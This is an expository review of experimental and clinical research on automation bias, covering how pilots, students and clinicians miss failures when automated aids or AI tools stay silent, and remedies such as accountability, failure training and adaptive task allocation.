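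The students also had to respond to something every 40 seconds, so they knew another event was always coming. On a night shift where nothing needs a response for six hours, the aid's silence is combined with monotony, which the experiments behind the well-known percentages did not include. The percentages are therefore probably too optimistic for quiet jobs, although the constant tasks in the laboratory also divided the students' attention in a way that a quiet shift does not.

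### Pilots and air traffic controllers

Professionals might do better than students, who have little experience to draw on and little to lose, and one set of results gives this some support. In work that Gawron summarises, non-pilots detected 70 percent of engine malfunctions when they monitored the gauges themselves and fewer than 40 percent when automation was monitoring. Pilots seem to have done better with the automation, but they still detected fewer than 60 percent.

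Mosier and colleagues tested airline pilots who flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. In simulated flights, the automation failed without announcing it, for example by not carrying out a change of heading or altitude that the pilot had entered. The displays showed the discrepancy, but the pilots missed a little over half of these events. The more experienced pilots were, if anything, more likely to make omission errors.

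That pattern could come from several years of watching an automated system work correctly, or from a habit of looking only where problems have turned up before. The study provides no way to distinguish between these explanations. It also had no group flying without automation, so it doesn't show how many of the same events the pilots would have missed anyway. The students' 41 percent, by contrast, can be compared with a 3 percent baseline. The effect of making pilots accountable for their performance belongs in the discussion of other attempted remedies.

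Galster and Parasuraman (2001) compared automated and manual monitoring among private pilots qualified to fly on instruments. They simulated the engine-indicating and crew-alerting system, an airliner display that monitors the engines and shows a message when something is wrong. The pilots detected fewer engine malfunctions with this system than when they monitored the engines manually. The result matters because manufacturers install this kind of display in aircraft, whereas one could object that the message box Skitka's participants used was too artificial for a real cockpit.

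In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman gave experienced, fully qualified air traffic controllers an aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft. The setting was "free flight", a proposed arrangement in which pilots share decisions about their routes with controllers, so traffic no longer follows patterns the controller has laid down. While the aid worked, the controllers performed better and reported less mental workload. When it failed to announce a conflict, they were less likely to detect that conflict than when they worked without an aid.

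So expertise doesn't remove the effect. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a literature review, reaches the same conclusion and adds that simple practice does not overcome complacency. It is less clear whether expertise reduces the effect, because the professionals and the students mostly did different tasks. The rate at which pilots overlook a failed heading change can't be compared directly with the rate at which undergraduates overlook a pointer.

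### Looking without noticing

Metzger and Parasuraman also recorded where the controllers looked. Those who missed the unannounced conflict had looked at the radar display less often when they had the aid. This is better evidence of complacency than a missed conflict alone, because it shows that the controllers also checked less. It also suggests a simple remedy, which is to show the raw information where the person is already looking.

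In *Effects of display superimposition on monitoring of automation* (1997), Duley and colleagues laid the engine gauges over the steering display instead of leaving them in a separate part of the screen. Participants who were keeping the target centred therefore had the gauges in front of their eyes the whole time. They still detected fewer malfunctions when automation was responsible for the gauges than when they monitored them by hand, which suggests that people can look at a gauge without taking in what it shows.

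People can look at information without taking it in. Bainbridge described operators who write down readings without noticing what they are. Research on wrong automated advice has found something similar in people who call up the contradictory information, look at it, and carry on as if they had seen nothing unusual. Eye-tracking can therefore show that someone failed to look, but not that someone who did look was monitoring properly.

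The students in Duley's experiment had the gauges in the middle of their field of view, and they still did worse than people who knew that nobody else was watching. Putting evidence on the screen gives the operator a chance of catching a problem, but how good that chance is depends on who the operator thinks is responsible for catching it. This matters when a designer defends a system by pointing out that the operator had access to everything.

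### Is silence worse than wrong advice?

In Skitka's experiment, people followed the aid's wrong instructions 65 percent of the time and missed events it did not announce 41 percent of the time. This is surprising because a wrong instruction named a gauge they could have checked at a glance, while an unannounced event gave no hint of where or when to look.

Airline pilots made the same kind of mistake in a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, when the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available. According to Aviation Today, virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, yet on a questionnaire afterwards they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

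Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compared the two kinds of failure in 2015. Participants diagnosed faults with an automated aid, which then either gave a wrong diagnosis or stopped giving one. A control group had no aid. A correct aid made diagnosis faster and more accurate. Losing it made people slower and somewhat less accurate, but a wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy much more. The researchers concluded that wrong advice is the more troublesome failure, and that an aid should show when its diagnosis is less certain.

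This is reasonable evidence about diagnosis, but it doesn't settle the question for alarms. Someone diagnosing a fault already knows there is one, so if the usual recommendation does not appear, they can notice its absence and work without it. An operator whose alarm fails to sound has no such warning, because alarms are also silent when nothing is wrong. "Automation gone" in the 2015 experiment was therefore a milder failure than the silence in the gauge experiment, and the comparison probably understates the harm of missing advice.

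*No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* (2018) found no general difference in how much an aid's misses and false alarms harmed speed or accuracy. Participants searched simulated baggage images, alone or with an aid that tended either to miss targets or to raise false alarms. Those with the miss-prone aid did respond faster when a target was present. A baggage screener has to give a verdict on every image, and so still has reason to look when the aid is silent. A control room operator may have no reason to look unless an alarm sounds, which could be why silence does more damage there.

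Even if people are worse at resisting bad advice from automation than at noticing events it doesn't announce, that ranking doesn't apply to a filter that withholds cases, because the operator can overrule a false flag but can't review a case they never receive.

Research on newer AI systems has tended to focus on advice. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 peer-reviewed studies in fields that include healthcare, law and public administration, and defined automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. That definition fits a chatbot's wrong answer better than a contract-review tool's failure to mention a dangerous clause, because the tool makes no recommendation about the clause. To adapt the gauge experiment to such tools, researchers would need to plant problems that the AI does not mention, leave the full documents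 open to the participants, and have a second group read the same documents unaided. An experiment that scores only how often people accept the AI's mistaken statements would miss errors of omission.

### The charge that complacency is a folk model

Some researchers think that "complacency" explains nothing. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that complacency, like "situation awareness" and other popular terms, is a folk model, which replaces one label with another instead of breaking a phenomenon down into measurable parts. For example, people may say that an operator missed a warning sign because he was complacent, when their only evidence of complacency is that he missed the sign. Such an explanation can't be proven wrong, and people can stretch it to cover almost any accident.

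Attempts to measure complacency as a personal trait show how hard it is to avoid circular reasoning. MITRE's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021) describes the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, a questionnaire in which people rate their agreement with 20 items. In a 2001 experiment, Prinzel and colleagues used it to classify participants as high or low in complacency, depending on whether they scored above or below the group's median. This is a normal way to form two groups of equal size, but it labels half of any group highly complacent, however carefully its members monitor. The label is informative only if the scores predict what people miss.

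The experimental evidence better answers the charge against the word "complacency". Skitka's comparison doesn't depend on the word, since it counts misses on the same six events with and without an aid. The claim that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention is also testable. If it is true, the misses should largely disappear when the other tasks are removed, and they did in experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues. Metzger and Parasuraman used eye movements to measure checking separately from whether the person caught the failure. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* builds on results like these to tie complacency to conditions that an experimenter can create or remove.

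This reply does not answer Moray's objection that checking less is not the same as checking too little. Most of these experiments used the unaided group, or the group with the changing automation, as the standard, without working out how often a sensible person would have looked. The results are therefore stronger evidence that automation affects monitoring than that operators deserve the blame implied by "complacent".

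Duley's result makes it harder still to define complacency by eye movements, because participants missed things that were in front of their eyes. If complacency includes both a low rate of looking and a normal rate of looking that takes nothing in, the concept starts to become as elastic as Dekker and Hollnagel said it was. An experimenter can reduce this problem by comparing the same display with and without automation. An accident investigator usually has one missed event, no unaided comparison and no record of where anybody looked, so the charge of circularity is hard to answer.

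## Experiments on accountability, exposure to failures and adaptive task allocation

If people watch less closely because an aid seems to be watching for them, an employer might try to make them feel responsible again. The easiest way is to hold them accountable, which in psychology means leading them to expect that they will have to justify their actions to someone else. Mosier and colleagues tried this with students and commercial pilots because accountability had reduced many other biases in judgement, though nobody had yet established whether it would also work when people were carrying out a task.

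In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors with an automated aid when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Both kinds of accountability give people a reason to check the gauges. Accountability for speed might instead give them a reason to follow the aid without checking. Employers therefore have to decide what to hold staff accountable for, as well as whether to hold them accountable at all.

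Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had less success with pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft. Imposing accountability on them made no significant difference to their performance. In a further comparison, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation checked it more and made fewer errors.

This second result is a correlation, because the experimenters did not assign pilots to feel accountable. Randomly assigning accountability should spread careful and careless pilots roughly evenly between the groups, so a difference between the groups probably comes from the accountability. The pilots who reported feeling accountable may have been more conscientious to begin with, and would have checked more regardless of what an experimenter told them. If they answered the question after flying, catching several faults may also have made them more likely to say they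 felt accountable. The researchers made this comparison only after the planned one had come out negative, which raises the odds of a chance finding.

The null result may mean that the pilots were already accountable, not that accountability is useless to them. An airline pilot answers to an employer and a regulator, and would be on board if the aircraft crashed. Having to explain their performance to an experimenter adds little to that. A student taking part for course credit starts with almost nothing at stake. If this explains the difference, adding accountability will help least in dangerous jobs, which usually have plenty already.

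### Warnings, prompts and a second person

Skitka tested several other remedies at once in the experiment with 144 students. Forty-eight flew alone and the rest flew in pairs. In each pair, one student steered and pressed the buttons, while the other helped watch the instruments and worked through a sheet of 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

The instructions also varied. Some students were told that they could check the aid's directives against the instruments, and others were told that they had to. A third group had to check every directive and also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. In half the sessions, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with each directive.

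Neither teaching students about automation bias nor ordering them to verify directives had a detectable effect on omissions, which averaged 1.85 out of six. The lessons about automation bias did reduce commission errors, from 3.84 out of six with the ordinary instructions to 2.59, but the order to verify had no reliable effect on them.

The experiment's design explains some of these failures. "Verify" appeared only alongside a directive, so students saw no prompt when the aid missed an event. An order to verify directives was irrelevant in those cases too. Only the lessons on automation bias covered missed events, by telling students to watch the instruments even when the aid had not prompted them. These lessons may have failed because the aid is silent for most of the flight, so nothing reminds a person to apply them at a particular moment, as a directive does.

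More surprisingly, adding a crewmate did not detectably reduce omissions. If a lone student misses about 31 percent of unannounced events, two students watching independently should both miss the same event only about 10 percent of the time, which would cut omissions from 1.85 to about 0.6 out of six. With 48 crews of each size and the spread of scores that Skitka reports, the experiment had a better than 90 percent chance of detecting a drop that large, but it could easily have missed a smaller one, such as half an error per flight. The result is therefore good evidence that a second person doesn't work as a fully independent check, but only weak evidence that a second person adds nothing.

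Skitka had expected that adding a crewmate might make monitoring worse. In one earlier experiment on shared effort, three-person groups made more than twice as many errors as individuals when watching for brief flashes on a screen. The co-pilot's multiplication problems may matter as much as the shared effort, because people miss more of the automation's failures when they have other work. A crewmate who only watched the gauges might have done better, but few employers would pay someone to do only that.

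### Letting people see the aid fail

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared telling people that an aid can fail with letting them find out for themselves. Engineering students in Berlin supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The system ran by itself but occasionally developed a leak, a blocked valve or a faulty sensor. An automated aid normally raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and listed the steps for dealing with it. The student then had to carry out those steps and order the repair.

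The student could check everything independently, but had to click on a tank level or gas flow to see it, and the reading disappeared after ten seconds. They also had to record a value once a minute and click on a symbol whenever it appeared. The simulation logged every click, so the researchers could measure both how much students checked while the aid was silent and whether they caught a fault.

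All the students had a four-hour session on finding and managing faults by hand. On a second day they learned to use the aid, and the experimenters warned them that it might fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid then handled all ten practice faults correctly for one group, the information group, but failed to announce two of the ten for the other, the experience group. To make sure the experience group knew about these failures, the experimenters asked the students to record every fault and gave them feedback after each 20-minute practice unit. The experiment therefore tested the combined effect of encountering a miss and having somebody point it out.

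The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, did not announce the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth. The researchers counted an omission error if the student had not responded to an unannounced fault before a reading, such as the oxygen level, passed the outer limit of its range.

| Measure | Information group | Experience group |
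|---|---|---|
| Readings called up per minute before the first nine faults | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Omission error at the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Omission error at the second unannounced fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |

These percentages come from very few people. The researchers excluded one of the 24 students for not following the instructions. The experience group's 18.2 percent must be two people out of 11, which leaves 12 for the information group. But 80 percent of 12 is not a whole number. The information group's figures fit eight out of ten at the first miss and two out of nine at the second, and the paper doesn't explain why the others are missing.

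The main finding holds despite this problem. Even if the analysis had left out two students at the first miss and both had noticed the fault, the comparison would be eight out of 12 against two out of 11. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in the expected direction less than 3 percent of the time. The size of the effect is much less certain. Training might prevent most omissions at a first miss, or only a modest share.

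By the second miss, on the thirteenth fault, the gap between the information and experience groups had almost disappeared. Bahner and colleagues take this as further evidence that experiencing a failure changes behaviour, since the information group had now experienced one too. Many of those who responded too late to the tenth fault presumably still noticed it once the readings became extreme. The thirteenth fault might have been easier to spot, but the experience group did no better on it than on the tenth, which counts somewhat against that explanation.

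If this reading is right, the training protected people about as much as experiencing one failure would have. That can matter a great deal in a power station, where the first missed alarm may be the only one. But operators who have already experienced an aid's failure may gain little from such training.

The experience group checked about a third more often, but students who caught the first miss had not checked significantly more than those who didn't, which fits this explanation less well. With so few people, this could easily be noise. It could also mean that the training changed both how often students called up the readings and how well they took them in, and a log of clicks records only how often.

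### People learn about the failure they have met

Experiencing missed alarms did not make the same students less likely to follow the aid when it gave them a wrong diagnosis. About 74 percent of them ordered the repair it recommended, with nearly equal numbers from each group. For the first nine faults, both groups had checked about 60 percent of the readings relevant to each diagnosis.

An earlier experiment from the same laboratory, described by Bahner and colleagues, found the reverse. Students who met false diagnoses during training, instead of missed alarms, later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard that failures were possible, but they did not look at the system more when the aid gave no alarm. Training people to doubt an aid's diagnoses therefore does little to reduce omission errors.

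This behaviour was quite reasonable. During practice, the experience group saw the aid fail to respond when it should have, but every diagnosis it gave was correct. They therefore had reason to distrust its silence and trust its diagnoses. However, the practice session was unrepresentative, and students had no way to know this except from the general warning that everyone received.

A later experiment suggests that the misplaced confidence can last. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a similar simulation, in groups whose automation was fully reliable, prone to wrong diagnoses or prone to missing faults. A week later, they all worked with automation that gave one wrong diagnosis and missed one fault. Those who had trained with misses showed very high automation bias when the diagnosis was wrong. Across the groups, the wrong diagnosis led to many more errors than the missed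 fault did. By the end of the test session, the differences in trust that the training had produced were gone.

Earlier work on reliance and compliance suggested that distrust caused by one kind of error can spread to the other, but in the Berlin experiments it mostly did not. This is possibly because a missed alarm and a wrong diagnosis involve visibly different functions, whereas a miss and a false alarm are both errors of the same alarm. Bahner and colleagues consider such specific distrust desirable, since a person who can tell an aid's good parts from its bad ones can trust each about the right amount. It also makes more work for training departments, because the course has to include every important way the aid can fail.

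### How long the lesson lasts

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, followed the effect of one failure over a longer session. They gave 88 engineering students an improved version of the life-support simulation. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. Everyone then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one at the end.

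Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail (about 20 percent) followed that final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had experienced an earlier failure. In the longer sessions, students who had experienced a failure called up 97 percent of the readings they needed to verify each correct diagnosis, compared with 92 percent for the others. The difference persisted through all four half-hour blocks.

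Trust in the aid fell sharply after the first failure and slowly recovered as the aid kept being right, but the students continued their extra checking throughout. A manager who used a questionnaire about trust to find out whether the training had worn off might therefore wrongly conclude that it had. Checking may have become part of the routine early on and stopped depending on what the students thought of the aid.

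The aid always raised the alarm, so the experiment measured only commission errors. It shows that one bad experience can change people's checking for about two hours. It did not test whether a missed alarm has an equally durable effect on how people watch a silent system, and the results on specificity are a reason not to assume that it does. Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects develop over months and years at work, while a laboratory has to compress them into a few hours.

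*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The experiments support this if "prevent" means eliminate, since two of the 11 students who had practised with missed alarms still overlooked the first one in the test. Instructions have been particularly ineffective against omissions. Skitka's lessons did not reduce them, and in Berlin most of the students who had only a warning failed to respond to the first miss. Every student in Berlin had the warning, so the experiment can't show whether it helped a little. But practice with real misses probably reduces omission errors, at least for the first miss and for a while, so the review's wording is too strong if it leads an employer to expect nothing from training.

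It is also hard to decide how many failures to include in training. In the Berlin experiment, the aid missed two of ten faults in practice and two of 14 in the test, so students were right to expect frequent misses. Suppose a real alarm misses one fault in 10,000. A course in which it misses one in five teaches operators to check far more often than the risk may justify, and their other work will suffer. A course with a realistic miss rate would almost certainly contain no misses. Training of this kind therefore has to exaggerate the miss rate, and its benefit depends on operators remembering that the alarm can fail without expecting it to fail as often as it did in the course.

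### Handing the task back

Another approach is *adaptive task allocation*, in which the system moves a task between the person and the automation during the work. Designers usually do this to even out the person's workload, but it can also interrupt a long period in which the person has relied on the automation to monitor the gauges.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested adaptive allocation over three half-hour sessions of a simulated flight, again with only the engine gauges automated. In one group, everyone took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, and then the automation resumed. The researchers called this model-based allocation because they had fixed the timing in advance. In another group, which used performance-based allocation, participants took over only if their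 own monitoring had been poor up to then. Both methods improved people's monitoring of the automation.

The experiment doesn't fully explain why the handover worked. Ten minutes of looking after the gauges may have reminded people what a malfunction looked like, or that malfunctions were common. The handover may also have worked merely because it changed the routine. In the earlier experiments where the automation's reliability rose and fell, people never took over the gauges completely, but they still monitored better than people whose automation had constant reliability. Adding a group that spent the same ten minutes on an unrelated change of routine would help separate these explanations.

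*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) tested whether people perform badly just after a handover. The 24 young adults in the study did the steering, fuel and gauge tasks in ten-minute blocks. In each of four cycles, they did all three by hand, then with one automated, then by hand again. Automating one task improved performance on others at first, but the benefit shrank with practice. There was no lasting loss in performance when people took the automated task back. However, each version of the experiment had only six people, so it could have missed a moderate loss, and ten minutes of automation is too short for people to forget how to do a task.

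Longer dependence on automation may do more harm, which is another reason for occasional manual work. In a separate experiment, Manzey and colleagues had students manage faults by hand before and after a period with an automated aid. Students whose aid had only diagnosed faults or recommended actions were better at stabilising the system by hand in the last block than in the first. Students whose aid had also carried out the repairs did not show the same improvement.

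The 1992 report also shows why a planned handover is better than an unplanned one. In its second experiment, the automation stopped working entirely for the last 20 minutes, while a green "OK" light stayed on. People whose automation had been constant until then began to catch more malfunctions, but they never reached the level of those whose automation had varied. Both groups had detected malfunctions about equally well during practice without automation. In a planned handover, people know the gauges are now their job and do not have to infer it from a run of uncorrected readings.

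Performance-based allocation is harder to use outside a laboratory. In a simulator, experimenters can score a person's monitoring because they programmed each malfunction and know which ones the automation will ignore. A real alarm system has no record of the faults it missed, so an employer has to plant artificial faults or base the handover on something easier to measure. Lagu, in *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, compared performance and heart rate as triggers for the handover, and compared handing over a whole task with handing over part of it. Heart rate can be measured continuously, but it is at best an indirect sign of whether somebody is looking at a gauge.

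The usual purpose of adaptive automation also conflicts with using it to reduce missed failures. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the goal as keeping a person's workload within a proper range, so the automation does more when the person is busy and less when things are quiet. It cites several studies that report better performance, lower workload and better-maintained skills. But people in the gauge experiments missed failures because they were busy with other tasks. A system that responds to workload would leave the gauges automated at those times, and one that responds to monitoring performance would give more work to someone who is already struggling. A fixed schedule avoids the conflict only if somebody can predict the quiet periods.

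### AI aids, and cases the person cannot see

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, note that people increasingly work with AI-enabled decision support in both high-risk and low-risk settings. All the experiments on accountability, training and task allocation described here instead used scripted aids with a few planted errors, which gave people a fair chance to learn how the aid failed.

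The Berlin results suggest testing whether a lawyer who has caught a contract-review tool inventing a clause starts checking every clause it quotes, but still does not read the contract for clauses it left out. If so, training for such a tool would need examples of both errors. A trial could easily imitate adaptive allocation by having the lawyer read every tenth contract without the tool, then counting how many clauses missed by the tool they find in the next nine. An AI tool may also change with each new version, so experience with an older version's omissions could direct attention to the wrong places.

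All the remedies in this section change how people examine the cases they see, so they cannot recover a case that the filter withholds. In the earlier example of 100,000 cases, the filter cleared 40 real problems. If reviewers could still see the cleared cases, and training raised the share of these problems they noticed from 20 percent to 82 percent, they would find about 33 instead of eight. That increase assumes the Berlin percentages would carry over, which is unlikely. If the filter withheld the cleared cases, reviewers would find none of the 40, with or without training. Temporarily handing the work back to reviewers would help only if they received the unfiltered cases during that time. They would then find problems because the filter was off, which amounts to sampling the cleared cases.

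## Studies of clinicians when the software raises no alert

Clinical studies test people who do the job for a living, rather than students watching gauges. Researchers might ask a breast radiologist who has already read thousands of X-rays to read sixty more, and a biopsy or later scan has usually established which of the sixty show cancer. In most of these studies the clinician can see all the evidence, so they concern unprompted cases, except for studies of systems that clear images without a human reader.

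### Mammograms without marks

The City University group studied R2 ImageChecker, a mammogram-marking program from the early 2000s that is now long outdated. It placed about two marks on the average case, many of them false. In a British trial, 50 readers examined 180 cases both with and without the program, and on average it made no detectable difference. But the trial included only about 16 cancers that the program had missed, too few to show how its failures affected readers.

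In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) put together a harder set of 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The program had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, marked only the wrong places on 11, and put no marks on 9. Twenty readers from the earlier trial read the set with the program's output, without being told that it would fail so often. They recalled only 52 percent of the women with cancer. To check whether the cases were simply hard, the researchers had 19 other readers examine the same films without the program.

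| Cancers | Recalled by readers with the program | Recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 with no marks | 21% | 46% |

Six experienced readers, told where each cancer was, helped the researchers identify six unmarked cancers that were probably undetectable on the films. With those cancers excluded, readers recalled 33 percent of the remaining unmarked cancers when they used the program and 54 percent when they did not.

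The researchers ran the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers to the groups at random. Readers with the program also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers. That nine-point gap could be chance, or these readers may have been stricter about recalling patients to begin with. Subtracting it from the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers leaves 16 points, a rough estimate of the effect of the missing marks.

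Films without marks were fairly unusual, so readers could reasonably take the absence of marks as a sign of health. On unmarked films of healthy women, readers with the program were right 94 percent of the time, against 88 percent for those without it. Relying on the absence of marks led readers to miss cancers, but it also spared some healthy women a recall. Half the cases in the test set were cancers, which made this reliance look much more harmful than it would be in screening, where almost every unmarked film is normal.

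### Who gained and who lost

In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalyzed the original trial to see whether the lack of an average effect hid opposite effects. They ranked readers by the share of cancers they recalled minus the share of healthy women they recalled when working without the program. They ranked cancers by how many unaided readers had missed them.

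When using the program, the 44 lower-ranked readers gained 1.6 percentage points in sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers, or less than one extra cancer each. The six best readers lost 14.5 points on the 15 harder cancers, or about two cancers each. The program had missed most of the harder cancers. Its failure to mark a cancer can harm only the performance of readers who would have found that cancer on their own, and the best readers are the most likely to find the difficult ones.

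This result warrants caution because the researchers chose the dividing lines after looking at the data. People who rank highest on one performance also tend to do worse on the next, because luck helped them reach the top. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this effect had little influence because a reader's rank was not significantly related to sensitivity. With six readers and 15 cancers, the lack of a significant relationship is only modestly reassuring.

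Readers sometimes recall a patient because of something other than the cancer. In *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) entered 2,889 of the trial's paper reports into a database to find which spots readers had marked. Among the 45 cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall, about 13.5 percent of recall decisions rested on something other than the cancer. Readers were more likely to detect a cancerous feature when the program marked it and less likely when it did not. They were therefore paying attention to the program, even though it had no effect on average.

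### Prescribing without an alert

A prescribing alert resembles the laboratory's monitoring aid more than a mammogram does, because the software checks each order and interrupts if it detects a danger. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 Australian medical students in their final two years prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list included one clearly unsafe medicine, for example because of its dose or a reaction with another drug. The students could look up any of the medicines in a standard reference built into the system.

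The students knew that the system had no alerts for three of the patients. For another three, it gave a correct alert about the unsafe medicine. For the remaining three, it gave no alert about the unsafe medicine and a false alert about a safe one. A student made an omission error by prescribing the unsafe medicine without correcting the problem, so reducing a harmful dose to a safe one did not count as an error.

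Students made omissions in 49.1 percent of cases when the software had no alerts, 8.3 percent when it alerted correctly and 77.8 percent when it failed to give an alert it should have given. If these rates held elsewhere, alerts would reduce omissions as long as they caught more than about 41 percent of unsafe orders. That calculation does not count the safe medicines that students left out because of false alerts.

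The 77.8 percent figure combines the effect of a missing alert with any effect of a false one, because every missing alert came with a false one. The false alert may have used up the student's attention or suggested that the system had already found the problem. The closest comparison in the mammography study is with films marked only in the wrong place. A version of the student study with no alert at all would show how much of the 28.7-point increase came from the missing alert alone.

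Task complexity made no detectable difference. Simple cases had three medicines and six pieces of information that might matter, while complex ones had eight medicines and 17 pieces. When the alert was missing, students made omissions in 79.2 percent of simple cases and 75 percent of complex ones. Interrupting them with a dose calculation made no difference either. Lyell and colleagues suspect that their two levels of complexity were too similar, since without alerts students missed nearly half the errors in both. The experiment still shows that people can make many omissions without a second continuous task, which had seemed necessary in the gauge experiments.

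The participants were students with little prescribing experience, and the patients were fictional. The students were also told that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, when the alerts failed in half the cases that had them. A hospital pharmacist who knows the drugs would probably miss fewer errors, with or without alerts.

### A sepsis alert in use

Hospitals can run an alert for years without knowing what it misses. Many American hospitals use electronic records software from Epic, which also supplied them with a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model against the records of 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them. The model missed 1,709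 of these cases (67 percent) at a threshold that would have produced alerts for 18 percent of all patients.

Clinicians still gave 1,030 of those 1,709 patients antibiotics in time, about 60 percent. They had the patient, the chart and the laboratory results, so they could recognize the illness without an alert. But the study had no comparison group of clinicians working without the model, so it cannot show whether the other 679 patients waited longer because there was no alert. The study counted the software's misses, and that count is only an upper limit on the omissions that the missing alerts could have caused.

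Epic released a revised version in 2022, which hospitals could tune to their own patients. Evaluations of such models have also become stricter. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) pointed out that a model can score well by detecting signs that doctors already suspect sepsis, such as an order for a test. When they counted only predictions made before clinicians had recognised the illness, Epic's model did about as well as chance. A model like that is most likely to raise no alert for the patients whom staff have also overlooked, who would benefit most from one.

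### Current AI and the clinician's own misses

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested current mammography software on ten readers from the British screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, median sensitivity fell from 71 percent unaided (ten cancers) to 39 percent with the AI (five or six).

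Cameras recorded the readers' eye movements. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. The lead author, quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), attributes the undetected lesions to reduced search. But a 6 percent drop in fixation rate seems too small to explain the loss of almost half the detections. Readers may have seen many of the cancers and judged them harmless, which would fit the raised threshold in the causal diagram by Alberdi and colleagues.

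Everybody read without the AI first, and readers may have become more reluctant to recall anybody by the second round. That would explain both why they missed more cancers and why they recalled fewer of the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked. Specificity on those cases rose from 21 to 39 percent, although following the AI's marks should have lowered it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the AI's three marks had scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked a false finding on it without the AI, but only two did so with the AI. Perhaps readers took a low score as reassurance, even though it came with a mark.

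The cases were also very unlike those in ordinary screening. The AI had classed 20 of the 60 as negative, and 14 of those 20 were cancers, whereas in a clinic almost every negative would be correct. The readers had little experience of working with AI, and the study tested only one product.

The overall effect on readers depends on how many cancers the AI misses. It missed 35 percent of the cancers in this test set, but 14 percent in a separate study described by RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America. If an AI misses 14 percent of cancers and readers lose 32 percentage points of sensitivity on those, the loss is about 4.5 percent of all cancers. To offset this, readers would have to gain a little over five points on the cancers the AI marks. This is only an illustration, because the two studies covered different patients, but it shows that readers could find more cancers overall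 with the AI even if they do much worse on the ones it misses.

*Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (2025) shows that gains and losses can cancel out. The AI found 35 of 47 aneurysms, which are weak bulges in a blood vessel. A junior radiologist found eight aneurysms only with the AI and six only without it, a net gain of two. A senior radiologist found 87 percent with or without the AI, gaining four with it and therefore losing four others. The AI did not cause every loss. In the old mammography trial, readers changed about 28 percent of their recall decisions between two readings of the same case, and ordinary inconsistency could explain much of that.

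Specialists sometimes overrule the AI when it raises no alert. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a study of children with brittle bones, reports 76 disagreements in which most of the radiologists were right and the AI was wrong. In 52 of these, the AI had missed a finding. These figures don't show the share of AI misses that radiologists catch, because they exclude any finding that most of the radiologists also missed.

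*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that second readers had about twice the odds of reaching a correct final decision when a wrong first opinion came from the AI rather than from a colleague. The AI had lower specificity than the human first readers, so many of its wrong opinions were false alarms. Second readers may be better at rejecting false alarms than at finding a cancer the AI missed. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8 percent) than with a human (85 percent).

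Clinicians' experience affects how much the software helps them. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports a study in which an AI workflow raised cancer detection among general radiologists but made no significant difference for breast specialists. Povyakalo and colleagues found a similar pattern with the old program, although the newer study shows no harm to the specialists. An average could hide such harm if it occurred only on difficult cancers.

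### When the AI declines to answer

If clinicians read too much into the absence of an alert, a designer could have the software display a message when it has no answer. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this on 259 American hospital clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. The clinicians chose treatments for patients in written cases. Each patient had trouble breathing, caused by pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, some combination of these, or none of them.

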